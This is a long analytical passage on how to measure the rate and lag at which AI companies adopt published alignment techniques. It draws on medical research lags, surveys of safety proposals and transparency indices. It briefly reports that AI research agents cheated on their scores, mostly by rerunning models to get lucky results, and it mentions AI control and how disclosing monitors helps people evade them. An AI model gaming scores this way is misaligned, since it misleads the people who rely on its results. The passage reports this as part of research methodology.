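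The sceptic is right about the numbers, and nobody should plan alignment research around 24 years or 17. The 2003 study and Ineichen and colleagues both arrive at a 5% success rate, but they measure different things. The 2003 rate is a share of promising laboratory findings, while the other is a share of therapies that had already attracted a review, so the match may be a coincidence, much like the repeated 17s. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a candidate. According to the commentary that Greek and Greek cite, the 2003 team searched about 25,000 articles to find their 101. If all of those articles count, five licensed treatments give a success rate of 0.02%.

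Licensing explains less of the delay than the sceptic supposes. Of the 101 findings, 74 had no published randomized trial after two decades, so most stalled long before a regulator would have had to decide on a licence. The expense of trials may still have put companies off. For the drugs that McNamee and colleagues traced, the median time from the start of research to the first clinical trial was 28 years. Practices that need no licence can also spread slowly. *So what?*, an article on implementation research, reports that doctors' advice to quit smoking took 13 years to get from publication into practice, the shortest time among five cancer-control measures. Thousands of doctors had to change their habits, whereas one company can decide to put an alignment technique into a frontier model, so it is reasonable to expect alignment lags to be much shorter.

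Medicine's lesson about sampling also applies to alignment techniques because it doesn't depend on why adoption is slow. Faster adoption would reduce one of the errors. If companies adopted every successful technique within a year, a list of successes would miss only some of those proposed in the past year, and its average lag would be nearly right. But the list would still leave out failures, so a planner couldn't use it to tell whether companies adopt half of all new techniques or one in fifty.

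Adoption is easier to trace in medicine than in AI. A drug licence is a public, dated record, so researchers can establish with some confidence that 96 findings did not lead to one. AI companies keep no public register of the techniques they use.

### Seventeen months

Lags can also change a great deal when conditions change. In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (June 2020), Hanney, Wooding and colleagues asked why a COVID-19 vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. The 17 months was a projection, and it proved too cautious. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

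The paper lists four ways to shorten a lag: spending more, running stages in parallel, accepting more risk and improving procedures. Vaccine developers did all four at once. Moderna initially skipped one stage of animal testing and began testing its vaccine on people two months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. It also aimed to start production before the trials were complete.

Some of the speed depends on when the count begins. The University of Oxford's Jenner Institute, for instance, had already worked on a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Counting from that research makes the lag years longer. The earlier work also helped developers by giving them vaccine platforms they could adapt to a new virus. Training pipelines that can easily take in a new method might similarly speed up the adoption of alignment techniques.

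So a planner should not treat past alignment lags as fixed. If companies came to see an alignment failure as an emergency, they could probably adopt a new technique much faster than before, though it is hard to say how far they would go. Hanney and colleagues doubt that other fields can repeat the concentration of money and attention that vaccines received in 2020. Lockdowns had closed many other laboratories, so concentrating on vaccines took less away from other research than it normally would. An AI company that did the same for alignment would have to take people and computing power from its next model while its competitors kept developing theirs.

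The 17 months applied only to the vaccines that eventually succeeded, and most candidates still had poor odds. An April 2020 survey counted 78 active candidates, only five of which had reached human trials, and around 90% or more of vaccine candidates usually fail.

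## Drawing up the list of candidates before looking at outcomes

The April 2020 survey of 78 COVID-19 vaccine candidates could include the failures because nobody yet knew which vaccines would fail. An analyst who wants to know what share of alignment techniques companies adopt usually starts years later, when the successes are famous. She can still draw up a list that includes the failures if she works in this order:

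1. Choose a source that someone completed by a known date in the past, such as a survey or a set of conference proceedings, and save a copy.
2. Write down which entries will count as candidates, and what will count as a company using each one.
3. Apply the rules to every entry, then freeze the list by publishing it with a date.
4. Only then look up what companies did with each candidate.

A list of techniques written from memory is quicker to make, but it favours those that were adopted. Once a company uses a technique in a product, other researchers build on it and courses teach it, whereas a method that nobody took up may appear only in its original paper. Someone recalling alignment ideas from 2017 today will probably think of learning from human feedback and little else. The list therefore includes nearly all the successes and few of the failures, which makes the estimate of π, the share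 of techniques eventually adopted, too high.

Knowing the outcomes also affects how an analyst treats borderline entries. She can easily persuade herself that a method nobody adopted was never a serious proposal. But learning from human feedback might have looked just as marginal in 2017, when researchers had tried it only on Atari games and simulated robots. The 2003 medical study left less room for hindsight because it selected articles that explicitly promised a medical use, which anyone can check.

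### Three kinds of source

A survey of named proposals is the easiest source to use, because its author has already decided what the candidates are. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven plans for training powerful AI systems safely. Hubinger warns that the list is incomplete. It covers only plans that build advanced AI directly through machine learning, so it leaves out attempts to find a fundamentally different way of building AI. It also leaves out safeguards around a finished model, such as the classifiers that block some requests to Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In a footnote, Hubinger mentions AI safety via market making, a proposal that appeared after he completed the list in May 2020, but he doesn't add it to the eleven. This is the right way to handle later proposals once a list is frozen.

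Hubinger calls his entries "some of the current leading candidates". An idea from 2016 that everyone had given up on by 2020 is unlikely to be among them, so a survey like this has some survivorship bias of its own. The bias will be smaller if the analyst uses a source compiled soon after the proposals came out.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers more of the field. It sorts a year of work, up to 30 November 2025, into about 70 agendas, which are bodies of work with similar methods or aims, or by the same people. It comes with a spreadsheet of agendas and papers, and with the data and code. The team used software to collect more than 3,000 links, filtered them with language models and checked the results by hand, which left about 800.

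The review relies on public information, and its compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work far enough along for a paper. They spent only about two hours on each entry and warn that a paper's absence is not strong evidence against its relevance. A commenter whose group's work appeared in the review reported that three entries linked to real work but gave titles that did not exist, and that a listed critique had only a placeholder link. An analyst should therefore check that every entry exists before freezing the list. She should also keep a dated copy of the source, because Arb Research invites corrections and edits them in.

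The largest source is *Whose Safety?* by Silva and Oduro (2026), who used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. The papers came from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro wanted to find out whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, and found that none of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. The 2,182 papers they classed as safety research could also serve as a pool of candidates for each year.

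That pool leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, which is a serious gap for alignment because companies often publish outside conferences. Only two papers in the pool are mainly about control, which means trying to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. Arb Research lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations working on control. Each paper has one primary topic, so some of that work may be in the pool under another heading, but an analyst who used only conference papers would probably miss much of it.

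| Source | Unit | Entries | Fixed date | Time from then to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Proposal | 11 | May 2020 | 6.5 years |
| Arb Research | Agenda | About 70 | November 2025 | 1 year |
| Silva and Oduro | Paper | 2,182 | End of each year, 2020 to 2025 | 1 to 6 years |

An older source allows time for slow adoptions to happen, but its candidates come from a field that has since changed a great deal. Hubinger's list predates ChatGPT. Arb Research's list describes the field much as it is now, but a method first published in the year it covers has had at most two years to be adopted.

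An analyst who wants to track techniques from now on could start with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026. It lists work that people want done, organised by research area, such as system evaluations or verification, so the analyst would still have to find the specific methods in each area.

### The eleven proposals and their parts

Nine of Hubinger's eleven proposals combine a way of training a model with a way of catching or preventing dangerous behaviour. Five of the nine train the model by amplification, in which a person answers questions with the model's help and the model learns either to imitate their joint answers or to win the assisted person's approval. The improved model then helps the person in the next round.

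Two proposals use reward modelling, the approach behind learning from human feedback. The narrow version limits the trained system to one kind of task. In the recursive version, an earlier model helps the person who gives the feedback. A third proposal trains a model to win debates against a copy of itself in front of a human judge, and a fourth trains agents in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation.

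The safety checks come in three kinds. Transparency tools let people inspect what happens inside a model. With intermittent oversight, a person assisted by a model looks for signs of deception at intervals during training. Relaxed adversarial training builds the overseer's judgment into the training, so the model learns throughout to behave in ways the overseer considers less likely to end in catastrophe.

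The two remaining proposals limit what the AI is used for. Microscope AI is a model that people study to understand the patterns it has learned from its data, so that they can make better decisions themselves. STEM AI works only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, in the hope that a system that has little information about humans will be worse at deceiving them.

A company can use only part of a proposal. Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools requires a reward model trained on human feedback, a system that halts when it meets an unfamiliar situation, and people who inspect the internals of both. OpenAI used a reward model of this kind for InstructGPT. Meta collected similar feedback for Llama 2-Chat, with over 1.4 million human preference comparisons according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Neither case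 shows that a company has deployed the full proposal, and both products were general assistants rather than narrow systems.

The table splits the eleven proposals into ten parts, with all versions of amplification counted as one.

| Part | Proposals that include it | Public reports of use in deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human feedback | 2 | Yes: InstructGPT, Llama 2-Chat |
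| Recursive reward modelling | 1 | Not yet searched |
| Amplification | 5 | Not yet searched |
| Debate | 1 | Not yet searched |
| Training in a cooperative environment | 1 | Not yet searched |
| Transparency tools | At least 5 | Unclear: the Frontier Model Forum lists probes as "employed or researched" |
| Intermittent oversight | 1 | Not yet searched |
| Relaxed adversarial training | 5 | Not yet searched |
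| Microscope AI | 1 | Not yet searched |
| STEM AI | 1 | Not yet searched |

A company may or may not use a part marked "not yet searched," and even a thorough search that found nothing would not establish that the company doesn't use it. The documented share is one part out of ten, or none of the eleven whole proposals. Further searching can only raise these figures, so neither is an estimate of π.

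An analyst also needs to decide in advance how closely a company's method must match the proposal to count as adoption. For example, Constitutional AI resembles the form of amplification in which a model learns to win the approval of a person who has an AI's help. Hubinger notes that the model can stand in for that person some of the time. A generous analyst could count Claude as a case of amplification, while a strict one would say that an AI judging answers against written principles is a different method. An analyst who decides only after learning that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI will be tempted to be generous.

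Each technique's lag should be counted from when it was proposed, not from the date of the survey. Hubinger cites papers from 2018 for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, and learning from human feedback dates from 2017. Counting from May 2020, when the survey appeared, would cut the lag for learning from human feedback from 55 months to 20. The eleven were proposed in different years, so they form only a loose cohort.

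### Agenda, method or paper

An analyst can get almost any adoption share by changing the unit she counts. Arb Research's review lists iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its output, as one agenda. It estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work on this agenda, including the post-training teams at most AI companies, so companies have adopted it by that measure. But the agenda's section on changes made after a model's initial training lists 16 papers and posts from 2025. If companies used the method from only one of them, the adopted share would be 100% when counted by agenda and about 6% when counted by paper or post.

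Counting papers can overstate the number of candidates, because several papers can describe one method. Arb Research lists four papers under inoculation prompting, in which developers prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it is less inclined to misbehave afterwards. Two of the four, by different teams, have "inoculation prompting" in their titles. If a company used the technique, an analyst counting papers would have to decide whether to record one adoption or four.

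Adoption lag is best measured for each method, since companies put methods into models. An agenda is too broad to have one date of first use, and papers are most useful for dating when a method was proposed. People can still disagree about where one method ends and another begins. Hubinger describes recursive reward modelling as effectively a form of amplification, and merging the two would reduce the ten parts in the table to nine.

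The categories also change over time. For its 2025 review, Arb Research split and merged many agendas and replaced its top-level division between controlling models and understanding them, so some entries on the 2024 list no longer exist under the same names. An analyst who froze the 2024 list should keep her original entries and record what became of each. If an agenda splits, the original entry counts as adopted when a company uses any method that belonged to it on the freezing date. If two entries merge, they stay separate on her list, and a company's use of one does not count as use of the other.

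Renaming mostly makes a technique harder to search for. The review cross-references iterative alignment to "prosaic alignment" and "alignment-by-default", and notes that academics sometimes write "steerability" where others write "alignment". A search for only the original name could miss an adoption, so the list should have a column for other names, which the compiler can add to without changing the entries.

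### Theory and methods for future systems

Some alignment research, such as theoretical work on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions (agent foundations), isn't meant to produce a method that a company could use next year. Most such theory doesn't count as a technique, because it gives a second team nothing to apply to another model. A planner with a new training method should leave it off the list, because she wants to know what happened to proposals like hers. A funder who wants to know how much alignment research ends up in products should include it, because the funding covered theory too.

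Methods for AI systems that do not exist yet are harder to classify. If a method needs a more capable model than anyone has built, its lack of use is weak evidence about companies' willingness to adopt new research. But an analyst who excludes such methods can excuse almost any failure as ahead of its time, and could also exclude methods that are later adopted. In 2017, a rule that candidates must work on the language models of their day would have excluded learning from human feedback, which became the best-known case of adoption.

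It is better to keep these methods on the list and label them, using only what the original publication says about the systems they are for. The analyst can then calculate the adoption share with and without them. If the two results are close, whether the methods are eligible doesn't matter much for her purpose.

Two of Hubinger's proposals could never count as adopted under the usual definition. STEM AI is too specialised to be a frontier model. Microscope AI is useful because people can learn from studying the model, so nobody has to deploy it. Leaving both on the list would count them as failures however useful they turned out to be. Without them, the documented share is one in eight.

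The definition of safety research can change the size of the pool even more. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those from an earlier study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27%, or about 510, the same way. They classed most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety was broader and included robustness and verification. If companies had adopted the methods in 20 of those 510 papers and in none of the rest, the adopted share would be about 4% under the narrow definition and 1% under the broad one.

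### How the pool changes from year to year

Agent foundations made up 17.6% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025. It would be easy to conclude that researchers had abandoned theory. But the sample has only 34 safety papers from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025, so the percentages correspond to about six papers and then about eight. The theory papers held steady while everything around them grew. (With so few papers in 2020, reclassifying a single one would move its category's share by about three percentage points.)

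Even so, the change in shares can distort comparisons of adoption across years. Work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers to 60% over the same period. Suppose companies eventually use 20% of that work and 5% of everything else. The overall adoption share would then be 7.7% for the 2020 papers and 14% for the 2025 papers. Companies would seem almost twice as receptive to safety research, even though they adopted each kind of work at the same rate as before. An analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing papers of the same kind, such as training methods from 2020 and training methods from 2025.

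Growth in the number of papers can have the opposite effect. If companies adopted the ideas from three of each year's papers, the adopted share would fall from about 9% for 2020 to 0.2% for 2025. Each researcher's chances would be worse because more people would be competing for the same number of adoptions, but the decline wouldn't mean that companies had lost interest.

A list can also grow partly because of more thorough searching. Arb Research's review went from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025, which the team attributes both to looking harder and to growth in the field. They estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would explain roughly 60 of the 500 additional links. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers more than doubled in the same year, and growth at that rate would explain about 360. On either figure, some of the increase is due to the search, so the 2025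 list probably includes more obscure work than the 2024 list, which could by itself explain a lower adoption share for 2025.

### When AI systems propose the methods

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment that makes it much harder to say what counts as a proposal. Working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, they set up teams of AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the team collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers for comparison.

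The adoption share depends on what counts as a candidate. Suppose a company adopted the best method for each of the ten failures. Its adoption share would be 100% if only those ten winners counted as candidates, and 0.6% if all 1,601 methods did. The researchers also sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families, based on earlier literature. Counting each family as a candidate gives 70 to 100 candidates, if no family occurs under two failures, and an adoption share of 10 to 14%.

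Most of the 1,601 methods were variations on a few known ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. A monitor also flagged 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Counting every method as a separate candidate would fill the list with near-duplicates, which would far outnumber the human proposals.

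The family is therefore a more sensible unit, as long as the analyst defines families before looking at outcomes. If she later gives one variant its own row because a company used it, she is choosing her units by their success. She should also report human and machine proposals separately. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150, so machine proposals could soon dominate any combined list. The share of proposals adopted would then fall sharply even if companies used as much human research as before.

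Before training, each agent had to describe its method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, so these write-ups could count as proposals. But a write-up that stays on the agents' shared forum is not public, so it cannot start an adoption lag. If a company's agents invent a method on Monday and the company deploys it on Friday without publishing it, the method has no adoption lag, however important it is.

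In machine-generated research, the system froze each write-up before anyone saw a result and kept it whether or not the method worked. No human field keeps such a complete record of its failures. If companies published these records, analysts would have a ready-made list of candidates.

The paper doesn't show that any method from the experiment has reached a released model. The closest case is a separate test in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods, so an eligibility rule would have to specify whether a new set of training examples counts as a technique.

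### Estimating what two lists missed

No source will contain every candidate, but an analyst with two independent lists can estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and see what proportion of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one list has 40 techniques, a second has 30, and 12 appear on both. (These numbers are invented and separate from the main invented data set.) The first list contains 12 of the 30 techniques on the second, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the candidates, the first should contain about 40% of those too. Its 40 entries would then be 40% of the total, which makes the total 100. In general, for lists with a and b entries and m in common, the estimated number of candidates is

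N = a × b / m

Here the estimate is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 techniques in total. The two lists together contain 58 different techniques, so an estimated 42 are on neither. We can't learn from the formula which techniques those 42 are or whether companies used them.

The estimate is too low if one compiler copies from the other's list. Suppose the second compiler took 10 of her 30 entries from the first list and found the other 20 on her own. About 8 of those 20 would also be on the first list, which makes 18 shared entries instead of 12. The formula then gives 67 candidates, when there are 100.

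Fame has a similar effect, even when neither compiler has seen the other's list. Suppose that 20 of the 100 candidates are so well known that each has a 90% chance of appearing on any given list. Lists of 40 and 30 entries would then share about 19 or 20, and the estimated total would be only 62. This will be a common problem with alignment techniques, because compilers are most likely to miss obscure methods.

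Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the analyst misses three of the 12 shared techniques because the lists name them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. If one list comes from conference papers and the other from blog posts, they may share only six entries, which raises the estimate to 200. Both lists also need to cover the same period and use the same unit, or the overlap is of very little use.

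Existing lists of alignment research borrow a good deal from each other. Arb Research began its 2025 review with the previous year's list and also drew on link collections by four other people. Comparing the review with any of those would make coverage of the field look more complete than it is. Silva and Oduro's list is a better match because its papers come directly from conference proceedings. An analyst could compare the 2025 papers on both lists after removing blog posts and unpublished preprints from Arb Research's, but would still have to reconcile two definitions of safety and allow for papers that appeared online the year before their conference. The resulting estimate would cover only conference papers and would probably still be too low, since the best-known papers are likely to be on both lists.

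## Recording adoption when companies disclose only part of what they use

Once the candidate list is frozen, the analyst must find out what companies did with each entry, and for most entries she will find nothing. A company may have ignored the technique, tested it and given up, or built it into every model it sells, and its published documents could look the same in all three cases. She therefore needs a way to record what she knows without guessing at the rest.

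### Five states

For each technique and each company, she can record one of five states as of a stated date.

| State | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Use documented | The company's own document says that a released model used the technique | A research paper by its staff, or wording such as "employed or researched" |
| Use reported second-hand | Someone placed to know, such as a former employee or an auditor, says the company used it | An outsider's guess from how the model behaves |
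| Non-use stated | The company says it does not use the technique | The technique's absence from a list of safeguards |
| Tried and dropped | The company or someone placed to know says it tried the technique and stopped | A later document that no longer mentions it, or a finding that it works badly |
| No information | A search of named documents found none of the above | A search that nobody has made yet |

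For each technique a company uses, a researcher should record the earliest and latest dates on which the company could have started using it. OpenAI, for example, was filtering its training data by July 2024 but may have started long before. If a technique is recorded as "tried and dropped", she should also note whether it ever reached a released model. If it did, it has an adoption lag, even though the company later removed it.

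Companies sometimes stop reporting things they used to report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Training still requires both, so the missing figures don't mean the company stopped using them. If a safety technique disappears from a company's documents in the same way, the earlier record of its use should stand.

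Companies rarely say that they don't use a technique, partly because few people ask. When the Index team asked companies for reports in 2024, several made clear for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. Companies may also have a good reason not to volunteer that they don't use a safeguard. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, warns that documentation of safeguards also helps offenders find the models that lack them.

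Two people should code each entry separately. Wan and colleagues did this for 1,300 company-indicator pairs, and the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them. The team then sent each company its draft scores. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 of their 100 entries, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. Sending companies a draft of the adoption record could fill in some of the "no information" entries.

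### Why "no information" can't mean "not adopted"

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, looked for five kinds of safeguard in the documentation of popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They covered ten language and multimodal models and six image and video models. (Their text says five of the latter, but their table lists six.)

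| Safeguard | Models whose documents report it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from training data | 8 |
| Training that makes safeguards hard to remove | 0 |
| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing where copies of the model end up | 0 |

For 71 of the 80 combinations of model and safeguard, the researchers found no mention of the safeguard. They warn that this does not mean the developers lacked it, and offer three explanations: developers may not use these techniques, may use them without saying so, or may be waiting for methods that work.

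An analyst could reasonably suspect that no developer yet uses training that resists tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, the best such methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining when outside teams test them. But the analyst should record this suspicion in a separate column from disclosed use, because the companies' documents would look the same if one developer had tried these methods without saying so.

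A positive entry for data curation can cover two techniques with different proposal dates. Some of the developers credited with it described safety work late in training rather than the filtering of the original data that Casper and colleagues consider most likely to survive tampering. The paper also cites a test in which a form of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, but a test of how well filtering works doesn't show that OpenAI stopped using it.

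In the invented data set, companies have adopted 60 of the 160 techniques by the closing day. Suppose they disclose only 30 of those adoptions and say nothing about the other 130 techniques. An analyst who records the 130 as "not adopted" gets an adopted share of 19%, when the true share by that day is 37.5% and the eventual share, π, is 50%. If she deletes them instead, only adopted techniques remain and the share is 100%. To avoid both errors, she has to keep the 130 rows and record their outcomes as unknown.

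### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 edition used a different test on a different group of companies, so the 17-point drop is not a reliable measure of change in openness. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were modified, often to make them stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score.

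The share of companies contacted by the team that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team had to compile reports on six companies, including Anthropic, from public material. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

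Some companies still seem to have become less open. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven fell, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37, while IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the Index's history. The new indicators can't easily explain why scores moved so far in opposite directions, since the companies were all scored on the same ones.

The indicators on mitigations are the most relevant to adoption. Eight of the 13 companies listed the safety measures they apply after a model's initial training. Five matched those measures to particular risks, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evaluations of how well the measures work. No company released enough for outsiders to reproduce such an evaluation. None of these indicators covers when a company first used a measure, so an analyst could not determine an adoption date even from a perfect score.

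OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM each met 80% of the indicators on model mitigations, while Meta, Alibaba and xAI met none. This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic account for every adoption on the list of six techniques. The scores are weak evidence of what the other companies do. Meta scored zero for Llama 4, although it had trained the earlier Llama 2-Chat on more than a million human preference comparisons.

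*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also found that whether an open-weight model's documentation contains safety terms depends more on who developed the model than on how popular it is. Undisclosed adoptions will therefore cluster in companies that disclose less, and reading more documents from other companies will not reveal them.

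Research papers provide even less information. A July 2026 preprint co-written by John Ioannidis, who also worked on the 2003 medical study, covers 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion at some point up to 2025. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints *Science*'s news report on it. More than half of the companies had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or last author. Together, the 317 companies accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all the citations, and only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the qualifying papers.

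An analyst of adoption can learn more than the preprint suggests, because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports. OpenAI used these to announce InstructGPT and to name the first model to use the instruction hierarchy. An analyst who searched only the scientific literature would miss most of the public adoption dates.

### Effort

Companies leave safety work unpublished for several reasons, and each reason hides a different kind of technique. The 2025 post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and suspects that most of it goes unpublished simply for lack of time.

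Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, while Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work relevant to existential risk does get published. Both could be right, since French-Owen was describing a large effort on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection. Missing this practical work hurts a study of adoption more than missing the existential-risk work would, because practical fixes are more likely to be in a product.

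If companies leave techniques undisclosed mainly because writing them up takes effort, the public record will miss small engineering improvements that nobody considers worth a paper and methods borrowed from elsewhere. A company that adopts a university's technique has no discovery of its own to announce, so it may give the adoption one line in a system card or not mention it at all. Borrowed methods probably have longer lags than in-house ones, so omitting them makes adoption look faster than it is. The small improvements may have been adopted quickly, so omitting them could make adoption look slower, but only slightly, because the in-house lags on the public list are already close to zero.

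### Competition

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note that some research makes models both safer and more capable. For instance, a method that stops a model from cheating on coding tests makes the model safer and easier to sell. Publishing such research lets competitors improve their own models without doing the research themselves. In early 2024, Semafor reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

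The effect of partial disclosure on the measured lag depends on who invented the technique. If a company didn't invent the technique, it gains most from secrecy when it adopts before its rivals. The quickest adoptions then go unrecorded, and the average lag looks too long.

When a company develops a technique itself, secrecy usually delays the paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required several staff members to approve publication. Because the adoption lag is measured from publication, an embargo can make a company appear to have adopted its own research faster when it only published later.

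### Reputation

A company that knows of a good safety technique but finds it too expensive may want to keep it secret, since critics would ask why the company isn't using it. The closed-door post suggests this possible motive but cites no confirmed case. It has better evidence that companies dislike publishing problems they haven't solved. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and a former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

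Companies that disclose selectively mostly leave out failures, so the categories "non-use stated" and "tried and dropped" will be nearly empty. If an analyst calculates the adopted share only from techniques with a known outcome, it will be much too high. The lag may also look too short, because a company will readily announce that it put a new method into a product within three months but gains nothing from announcing that it took five years to adopt a well-known one.

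### Security

Some safeguards work better if attackers know little about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can generally say that it uses constitutional AI without helping attackers, but describing exactly how its classifiers or monitors work may show people how to get around them.

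Delaney and colleagues similarly say that interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, is fairly safe to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is not. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability and 10 about robustness. None was about controlling AI systems that a company doesn't trust. These counts cover only published work, and Delaney and colleagues say that leaving out unpublished work is potentially a serious limitation.

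Classifiers and monitors are separate from the model, so a company can add one without retraining the model. They may well have shorter adoption lags than training methods, in which case leaving them out makes adoption look slower than it is. This kind of secrecy is less of a problem for a study that covers only training methods.

### What selective silence does to the average

The invented data show how far disclosure can move the result. In each row below, companies behave identically and only their openness changes.

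| Invented data: what companies disclose | Fast adoptions known | Slow adoptions known | Average lag | Known share of all 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 | 20 | 2.33 years | 37.5% |
| Half of each kind | 20 | 10 | 2.33 years | 19% |
| All the fast ones, half the slow ones | 40 | 10 | 1.8 years | 31% |
| Half the fast ones, all the slow ones | 20 | 20 | 3 years | 25% |
| Everything, one year late | 35 | 15 | 2.2 years | 31% |

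When nondisclosure is unrelated to adoption speed, it lowers the known share but doesn't change the average. In the fourth row, the average equals the true mean of 3 years by chance, because the undisclosed fast adoptions offset the slow ones that haven't happened yet. A one-year delay in disclosure has the same effect as closing the data a year earlier, so an analyst who knows that companies take about a year to report what they use should move the closing date back by a year.

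A researcher can't tell from disclosed lags alone why a company stayed silent about other techniques. The possible reasons bias estimates in different directions, and nobody has measured how often each one applies. For in-house training methods, late papers and unadvertised failures seem the most likely problems, and both make adoption look faster or more common than it is. For classifiers and monitors, silence could easily make adoption look slower or less common than it is.

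### The case for openness and the case for withholding

Companies also have reasons to disclose their safety methods. Publishing a method can help a company recruit and improve its relations with regulators. It also reduces the chance that a rival's accident will put customers off AI. Outside experts can find faults that the company missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Sharing methods also saves companies from paying several teams to make the same discovery.

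The closed-door post accepts that some withholding is justified. A company shouldn't publish working attacks on a model that people are already using. It may want to check an alarming early result before announcing it. There is also some concern that models trained on papers about AI misbehaviour will learn to predict that they will misbehave too.

Most of these arguments concern the details of a method. An adoption study needs only the name of the technique, the model and the month of first use, which a company could usually disclose without helping an attacker. It would be harder to persuade a company that its competitors would learn nothing from this information. Delaying publication would help, since a date published two years late can still be used to measure a lag.

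### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a technique every day in a model it never releases. Under the definition of deployment used here, that technique has no recorded adoption lag, however much it protects the company's own systems. The gap between internal and public use can matter a good deal. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, for example, was in wide internal use late in its development, according to Charnock and colleagues.

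The date of internal use should have its own column. Suppose a company starts using a new monitoring method on its internal coding agents 4 months after the paper and in a released product after 14. The adoption lag is 14 months and the internal lag is 4. If the product is never released, there is no adoption lag to record, but the internal lag is unchanged. An analyst with only one column would have to leave out the internal use or count the method as adopted even though no customer has used it.

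The techniques most likely to be lost in this way are those for supervising AI agents that write code, run experiments or generate training data. Some evidence about them is public. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, and in 2026 METR published a risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. If an auditor like METR names a technique it saw in use, the analyst can code it as reported second-hand. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on internal models at least every 90 days, and they list the safety mitigations in place among the four top priorities for those reports.

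### What the law makes companies say

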